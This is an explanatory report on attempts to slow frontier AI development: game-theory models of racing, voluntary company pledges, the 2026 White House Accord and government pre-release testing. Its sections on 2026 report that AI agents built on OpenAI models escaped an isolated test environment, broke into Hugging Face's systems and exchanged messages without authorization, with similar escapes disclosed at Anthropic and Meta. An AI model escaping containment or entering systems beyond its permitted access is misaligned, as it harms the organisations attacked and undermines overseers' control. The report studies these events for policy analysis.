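# How policymakers and AI company insiders have tried to slow the frontier AI race, and what came of it

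## What pacing means and why companies find it hard to slow down alone

Pacing means deliberately slowing AI progress, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The term spread in the summer of 2026, after 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. Pacing concerns the small group of frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train frontier models. These are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of the pressure for pacing has come from insiders, people who work or recently worked at a frontier company, from staff researchers to chief executives.

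Supporters of pacing define it differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asks companies to take adequate time to safeguard their models and improve their alignment (how far a model's aims and behavior match what its developers intend), but rules out a halt to training. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a set capability level arrive in a given jurisdiction. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described it as companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, whether by choice or because they have to, in remarks reported in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Dean W. Ball, a signatory quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, means a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than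 today's. Under Ball's definition, progress could look faster than ever even if pacing succeeded, so the speed of new releases alone cannot show whether anyone has slowed down.

### Release pacing and development pacing

Release pacing means delaying or restricting access to a model that already exists. Development pacing means slowing the training of more capable models or the research towards them. OpenAI has committed to both in principle, promising to slow or stop the "development or deployment" of systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard.

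Release pacing is easier to observe, since customers notice when a product fails to arrive, and it keeps a dangerous capability away from people who might misuse it. It does much less to reduce danger inside the company, where staff can keep using a withheld model, including for research on its successor. The frontier can therefore keep advancing without the public seeing it.

Development pacing covers that internal work, but it may delay progress less than one would expect. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models companies that divide their compute (the computing work used to train or run a model) among customers, safety research and capability research. In Gan's illustrative example, a company that cuts capability research from 50 to 25 percent of its compute reaches the most advanced stage after 22.1 months instead of 18. Its total compute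 doubles every six months, which makes up for much of the cut.

### A race between two companies

Frontier companies say competition keeps them from slowing down alone. An example with two companies shows what that claim assumes. Each company either slows down or races, and the numbers stand for whatever that company values, such as profit or influence over the technology.

| | Both slow down | Both race | One races, the other slows down |
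|---|---|---|---|
| Winning alone is safe | 3 each | 1 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| An accident would also hurt the winner | 3 each | 1 each | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |

In the top row, the rival slows down, and a company gets 3 by slowing down too or 4 by racing. If the rival races, the company gets 0 by slowing down or 1 by racing. It gets more by racing in either case. Both companies reason this way, so both race and get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies it as the model behind the view that actors must race, which the paper disputes. The paper also warns against giving weight to anything but the order of the numbers in such tables, and that applies here too.

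The bottom row changes only the payoff for winning alone, from 4 to 2, because a company that wins by skimping on tests may suffer from the resulting accident along with everyone else. If its rival slows down, a company now gets 3 by slowing down too and only 2 by racing. If its rival races, it still does better by racing, which gets it 1 instead of 0. Each company therefore prefers to slow down if it trusts the other to do so. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race between states to build superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

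Whether a company is better off slowing down can depend on how likely it thinks the other is to do the same. Call that probability *p*. With the bottom row's numbers, slowing down is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so slowing down is better when *p* is more than one half. With the top row's numbers, slowing down is still worth 3*p* but racing is worth 1 + 3*p*, so racing is better however much the company trusts the other.

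This difference determines what verification can achieve. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that is certain its rival has slowed down still gains by racing, so inspection helps only if violations are penalized. The penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed the gain of 1. If inspectors catch half of all violations, for example, the fine has to be larger than 2. Companies can hardly fine one another, so the government has to set and enforce the limit.

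In a trust dilemma, inspection alone can be enough to secure cooperation. It only has to make each side more than 50% confident that the other will comply. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore argues that even far from perfect verification could sustain cooperation, with trust growing as each side sees the other comply. The government then has less to do. It can convene the companies, vouch for the checks and make clear that the agreement is legal. Legal clarity matters in the United States, where the law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output.

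Better information is less helpful near the end of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that verification reduces the pressure to rush early on, when no one is close to success, but that a developer who sees a rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system rather than lose everything. The paper proposes combining verification with a way of sharing the prize, which in the two-company example means raising the payoff of 0 and lowering the payoff of 4.

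### What formal models and an experiment add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the theoretical source for much of this reasoning. It models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

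Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. If a team slightly lowers its safety level *s*, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, where *e* is the hostility between teams. But with *n* teams, the cut also raises the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and teams choose full safety whenever *μ* is at least *en*. Two wholly hostile teams with *μ* = 1 would choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance is 80 percent. If the two teams are only half as hostile, both take full precautions and the risk disappears, which is roughly the effect of lowering the 4 to 2 in the simpler example.

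If the two hostile teams can see each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent, because the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. But each team in that model chooses once and cannot adjust afterward. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continuously and find instead that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks from pacing can build a larger lead before its rival reacts if new capabilities stay hidden for a while. The later model is the better guide on this point because frontier companies choose their speed repeatedly.

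It also explains when firms might pace themselves without any government. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and once the leading firm's capability outpaces that knowledge, both firms face a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is intermediate, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium, as in the trust dilemma, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. All-out racing is no longer an equilibrium when the danger is high, but pacing still is. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms both favor pacing.

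Gan's results are less encouraging for a company acting alone. In the model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on research shares, they would take 69 months. Each lab gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but considers only its own share of the danger its speed adds. When a single lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the safety benefit. Requiring every lab to put a quarter of its compute into safety research does not make up the difference. In the baseline, it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, while the common rule lowers it to 4.1 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. None of these figures is a forecast,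 and the model is useful mainly for comparing lone and common restraint.

People do not always behave as such models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these predictions by pairing participants, 338 in the main analysis, in a game of at least five rounds. A "safe" choice moved a player forward one step. An "unsafe" choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but added to the risk of a setback if the player won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Participants often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum was 90 percent, and raising it from 60 to 90 made no significant difference. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices, but they were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent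 had done so. They also tended to choose it more when they fell behind.

The experiment is limited because the risk fell on the player alone rather than on everyone, and because the findings about rivals came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed. Still, it weakens the hope that greater danger alone will make competitors slow down. Even where the payoffs favor mutual restraint, companies that see a rival speed up could do the same.

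### Why pacing became urgent in 2026

Which row of the table describes the real race depends on how likely the companies think a serious accident is and how much of the harm would fall on them. Two developments in 2026 bear on these questions in opposite ways.

Automated AI research, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, makes a lead more valuable. When each generation speeds up the next, which is called recursive self-improvement, a company that is slightly ahead may pull further away, and everyone else has less time to respond. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, though people still chose which problems to work on. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity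 gain. In a standard exercise in making AI training code run faster, Claude's average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

In the same publication, Anthropic argues that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which lab leads. A meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped, and training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. This argument is convenient for a company that would rather not stop, but the formal models independently support it.

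The second development made accidents look more likely. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, AI agents built on OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents attacked the company over six days, and some 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without authorization, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which drew on an investigation by the research institute METR. Early accounts had assumed that one or two agents were involved.

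The immediate damage was small. The agents took limited private data, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports no effect on its customers' data. OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible, delayed its largest training runs and called the episode a "warning shot". Experts who spoke to Fortune for *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated the computing cost of the investigation alone at $4 million to $15 million. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within weeks, so it is hard to blame the affair on one company's carelessness.

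The model that drove the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so rules about public release would not have applied to it. For pacing, this matters more than the size of the loss. In September, Amodei gave the incident and the acceleration of automated AI research as the two reasons for slowing frontier AI development.

### Four questions for every attempt

From the White House pledges of 2023 to the antitrust disputes of autumn 2026, officials, researchers and insiders have tried or proposed many kinds of restraint. The same four questions apply to each kind.

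1. **Did it delay or restrict anything that would otherwise have gone ahead?** Companies postpone products for ordinary reasons, and a promise to do what a company already planned changes nothing. The best evidence is specific: a training run that stopped, a launch that slipped, a group of customers who did not get access.

2. **Did competitors do the same?** A company that slows down alone may reduce the danger from its own models and still leave the race much as it was.

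3. **Could outsiders check?** Hugging Face reported the July break-in to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI identified itself five days after Hugging Face went public. No law compelled it to. As Booth (2026) explains in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, California and New York had passed laws on reporting safety incidents, but only for those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

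4. **Did it survive commercial and political pressure?** Restraint costs little until a rival gains ground or a government changes its mind. Anthropic had once committed itself to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It rolled that commitment back in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts, and its explanation began with the case of one developer pausing on its own.

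## Voluntary pledges at the White House and in Seoul, 2023 to 2026

Frontier companies have made three sets of joint promises to governments: at the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. All three are voluntary and carry no penalty for breaking them. Only the Seoul pledge includes a promise to stop work on a model, and each company decides when that promise applies.

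### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

On safety, the companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming), with help from outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. The tests were to cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and a model's ability to copy itself. On security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The companies made four more commitments to build public trust: to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly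 on what models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. Most of them were well behind the frontier, so they would have had to do little under the original wording. All the companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

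The pledges did not address how fast companies developed AI. The promise to bring in outside experts applied to major public releases, so a company could train a model as fast as it liked and use it internally before having to involve them. The promise would not have covered the internal model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

### How the signatories scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House document. Red-teaming, for example, became three indicators: whether a company tested its models internally, whether it used outside experts, and whether the tests covered all the listed risks. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on each indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480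 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 indicators, or 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

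| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Many companies passed only because they make no audio or image models |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 companies reported what their models can do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government |
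| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic tested for all the listed risks |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The last row has two averages because the paper gives Palantir 0 percent in the text and 100 percent in a chart. Either way, weight security has the lowest average of any commitment. It also matters for slowing the race, because a careful company gains little time by slowing down if a less careful one can steal its model. Companies may be prudent to withhold some details, since a full account of their defenses would help attackers. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more than they did.

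Companies did best where disclosure also served their business. Every company published a report on its model's capabilities, which is partly an advertisement. Sharing non-public information with the government has less commercial appeal. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for this through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to their models for testing.

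The six highest-scoring companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, high scores partly reflect what companies would have done without signing.

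### What a compliance score can show about restraint

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, not necessarily that it had broken one. The companies had agreed to publish proof of what they did only under the reporting commitment. The scoring could also be generous, since the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even where a company did something else that worked against it. They did this because the White House had not defined what would count as enough. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

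Still, the scores are good evidence of which companies gave outsiders something to check, and they make it harder for a company to claim success without outside scrutiny. Meta, for instance, said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models. The researchers did not accept this, since sharing had to go beyond public material.

The scores show almost nothing about restraint because none of the 30 indicators measures pace. A company would not have gained a point for holding back a model for a year to finish its safety tests, or lost one for doubling the speed of its research. The closest indicator to a measure of restraint is whether a company's trust and safety team has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. OpenAI did not meet it, despite having the highest overall score. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*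 (Basu, 2026) recounts a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The missing point did not predict this, and the warnings may have come from staff outside the trust and safety team. But a company can do well on 25 indicators without making clear who, if anyone, can stop a launch.

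A score taken after the signing also can't measure what the signing changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report about six months after a pledge, listing what they did for each promise and whether they would have done it anyway. For judging whether a pledge slowed development, the useful entries would be training runs the company stopped or launch dates it moved, with the test result that caused each change.

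### The Seoul promise to stop

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Ten were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. The others were Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. No Chinese company signed either of the two White House pledges.

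The Seoul commitments went further than the American ones on the point that matters most for pacing. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's severe risks below set thresholds, so the promise covered the pace of both development and release. Each company would set its thresholds where those risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, assess its models against them, and explain how it would keep the risks below them. For example, a company might set its threshold at a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If tests showed that a new model was close to that point, the company would have to show that its safeguards worked before releasing it. If the main danger was theft of the weights, it might have to improve its security before continuing training.

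The Seoul pledge was weak because each company chose its own risk thresholds, judged whether a model had reached them, and could rewrite them later. A company under pressure from a rival could loosen its rules instead of breaking them. Anthropic's February 2026 rollback of its pause commitment shows how this can happen.

The companies also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before Seoul. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days around the Paris meeting. xAI had a draft by then, which it replaced with a finished version in August, and several smaller signatories missed the deadline. The Frontier Model Forum helped by publishing technical reports on how to put such frameworks into practice. Setting a specific task with a deadline seems to have led several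 large companies to write down rules they had not published before, though companies give up much less by writing a framework than by delaying a model.

The best-known dispute over these commitments concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google opened the model to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish its first safety results until about three weeks later, with a fuller report after that. It said the first release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul promises, which included openness about safety testing. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had examined the model. The dispute depended largely on whether an "experimental" model that anyone could use counted as deployed. The signatories had not appointed anyone to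 settle such questions, so the two sides continued to disagree.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September 2026 Washington was considering stronger oversight, but industry would run either of the two regulators under discussion, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly called Trump about the proposal. Later that month Zuckerberg began work on an alternative.

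A source told Semafor that the idea for the pledge dates from a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping (Gold, 2026, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*). In NDTV's account, *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Zuckerberg sat next to the House speaker, Mike Johnson, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then talked to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about principles that the main AI companies could accept, and sent other executives a draft. Huang helped persuade them to join.

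Trump and six executives signed the result on September 29: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang. Others came to the White House that day but did not sign. Hindustan Times lists Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. The most striking is that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, since both had signed the commitments of 2023 and those made in Seoul. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) also notes that the two companies were missing.

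The document is one page long, plus a page of signatures. It calls for four layers of control at each company. It originally had no deadlines, but the companies added the dates below on December 3.

| Layer | What each company agreed to | Dates added in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
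| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems found | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and ensure that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

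This improves on the 2023 pledges in one respect. The first layer covers training as well as deployment, and the passage on hacking responds to the escapes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. Infosecurity Magazine counts four such cases at Anthropic, in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems without authorization. The promise would now cover an internal research model like the one that drove the Hugging Face attack.

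The Accord gives much less detail on how any of this would work. Business Standard points out that the government did not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. Each company hires its own auditor, and the signatories are to develop standards in regular meetings. The auditors report to the company's board, and no one is required to publish their findings. An auditor who visits from time to time also sees less than an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access. The Accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. It also sets no limit on compute, the speed of research or the timing of releases, so a company could comply in full and still go faster than before.

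The administration deliberately kept the Accord voluntary. Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown, and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves and that the Accord was "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* likewise describes it as a decision to stay with self-regulation. The only opening for stronger rules is the document's remark that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

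### The Super Intelligence Force and the first deadlines

On the day of the signing, Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. He named no members, and The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* noted that it was unclear whether the committee's decisions would carry any force. On October 4 Trump announced a different body, a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force, in a post that presented it as following from the Accord. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes the post.

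Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. He is a Wall Street lawyer and former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with no background in the technology industry. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*.

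The Force has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Officials cited by the Wall Street Journal said it would leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk. According to the Journal's reporting on the charter, relayed in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the Force will review AI's risks and the government's current mechanisms for reporting hacks, breaches and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. It may continue after the 120 days or hand its work to an agency. Trump did not say what powers the Force would have.

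The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* reports that Clayton expects oversight to develop through discussion and has compared it to finance, where firms built risk models in cooperation with the Federal Reserve and the SEC. The comparison leaves out the penalties a bank can expect if it misleads the SEC. Under Clayton, the agency brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions and obtained over $10 billion in penalties and repaid profits. AI companies face no comparable consequences for falling short of the Accord.

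The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5 to work with Clayton's. The new task force's job is to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It has no stated role in judging how fast or how carefully companies build their models.

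The first visible follow-up to the Accord came on December 3, when officials from the Force met the six companies and agreed on the dates in the table. The White House listed Musk's company as SpaceX, while the September reports had named xAI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies will also announce a process for monitoring alignment in critical areas, to keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. The dates make the Accord easier to check than it was in September, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the commitments are still voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. When that article appeared on December 6, the earliest deadline was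 more than three weeks away.

### Whether companies can police themselves

Self-policing has practical advantages. Wang and colleagues criticize the 2023 commitments but grant that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, pursue aims other than minimizing their legal risk, and use the same practices in countries with different laws. Companies can also reach a voluntary agreement quickly. The Accord began as a conversation at dinner and was signed by the following week, while Congress had yet to pass anything comparable. Zuckerberg defended it as a beginning that the whole industry could accept. Amodei, who wants frontier development to slow down, signed it and called it "a start".

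The administration's argument is mainly about China. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because falling behind would increase the dangers from adversaries and being first would make them easier to address. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Trump has argued that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage, and that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI. This is a reason to care who leads, but it does not show that the leader can control what it builds. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American frontier company, and no adversary or criminal had directed them.

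Critics doubt that companies will keep a promise when doing so becomes expensive. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, made this argument in June about an earlier executive order that set up another voluntary framework. He welcomed the order as a step in the right direction but said the government must be able to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security (CGTN, 2026). Neither the order nor the Accord gives anyone that power.

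Wang and colleagues add that companies can decline to join a voluntary scheme, carry out only part of it, or use it to look more careful than they are. They also expect voluntary measures to do worst where success depends on several companies acting together, as it clearly does with pacing.

How much the Accord could help therefore depends partly on which kind of race the companies are in. Audits without penalties will not change their choices in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma reliable information about rivals might be enough, and outside audits are one way to supply it. The auditors would have to examine how fast each company is moving, and the other companies would have to learn the results. Currently, each company's auditor reports to that company's board, and rivals may learn little more than that the company has hired one. The signatories could change this without a new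 law by publishing the auditors' findings and having the auditors record each time a safety problem delayed a training run or a launch.

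## Government testing of models before release

In government testing, public officials check a model for dangerous capabilities before release, whereas the 2026 Accord uses auditors hired by the company. CAISI does this testing in the United States and UK AISI does it in Britain. Both work by agreement with developers, and neither can block a launch. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to make such testing more regular. That month his administration also delayed one company's release and forced another to withdraw two models, but no public record shows that a test result caused either action.

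### How a test works

Testers can examine only what the company gives them. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, and that developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. A normal chatbot refuses to help with a nerve agent, for example, which reveals little about whether it could help. Testers can measure that ability on the modified version and then check how well the normal version's safeguards work.

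CAISI mainly tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. This lets government testers compare a model's answers with secret knowledge about weapons or hacking, which is their main advantage over private auditors.

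For example, CAISI and the company Scale AI developed a test of 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models. The models typically got about half the answers right, and the best got about 67 percent. They usually answered even when they had recognized that a question might be dangerous. The questions stay private so that developers cannot train their models on them. The scores do not settle whether a model is safe to release, because someone still has to decide how much help is too much.

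The developer receives the findings and may use them to improve its product. Officials learn what the model can do, and until June 2026 CAISI also published some of its assessments. The developer does not have to wait for the findings or act on them.

Testers have also relied on companies to tell them what to look for. A former federal official told CyberScoop (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*) that earlier tests involved "a lot of hand holding", with developers explaining what they expected a model to do. By May 2026, the official said, the government felt ready to examine a model on its own.

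### From two agreements to five

The US institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI the following June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation imposed in the name of national security, but the testing continued, and CAISI renegotiated both agreements to fit the administration's priorities.

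On May 5, 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Companies were therefore using the system, but CAISI did not report how many evaluations led a company to change anything. Tom's Hardware describes the five companies as every major American frontier lab, but Meta is not one of them.

When five rivals accept similar tests, a company gives up less by cooperating than it would if it cooperated alone. But the arrangement is fragile. Congress has not given CAISI a permanent legal basis, and its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and officials reportedly disliked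 his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months.

### How the June order was made

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview changed the politics of testing. Anthropic withheld the model from general release in April because of its hacking ability, and late that month White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for an executive order. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cites reporting that some officials wanted the government to see new models first, but without the power to stop their release.

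The draft that circulated in May set up a voluntary system in which the government could study a model for up to 90 days before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic spying and codes, would run classified evaluations. Some industry officials wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR.

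Trump had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on May 21 but called it off hours beforehand. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried about competition with China. Tech Times, citing Semafor, says that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI adviser until March, each phoned Trump between the night of May 20 and the next morning. They reportedly argued that even a voluntary 90-day review would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. Officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office took the same view.

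OpenAI, by contrast, backed the earlier text, and its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had broadly supported the plan for companies to work with the government. OpenAI had given CAISI access to its models since 2024, so a formal review may have seemed a smaller change to it than to Meta or to Musk's company, which had signed its agreement two weeks earlier. So the frontier companies disagreed about even a voluntary delay.

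Trump signed the order in private on June 2. According to BGR, the two notable changes from the May draft were that the review period had been cut from 90 days to 30 and the commerce secretary had been added to the officials to be consulted. Tech Times, citing Axios, credits Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, with the shorter period, the voluntary design and the clause against mandatory licensing. But CyberScoop's sources had already described the May draft as voluntary, so the shorter period is the clearest concession.

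Even supporters of testing could see a reason for the cut from 90 days to 30. In a voluntary system, a company that takes part could lose up to 90 days to a rival that stays out, and a 30-day limit reduces that disadvantage. But it also leaves testers a third of the time to find problems the developer missed.

### What the order provides

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a four-step procedure and a limit on the government's power.

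1. **A classified benchmark.** Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a secret way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

2. **Designation.** A developer can ask whether a model qualifies, even while the model is still in development. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director and other officials.

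3. **Early access.** The developer can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the developer.

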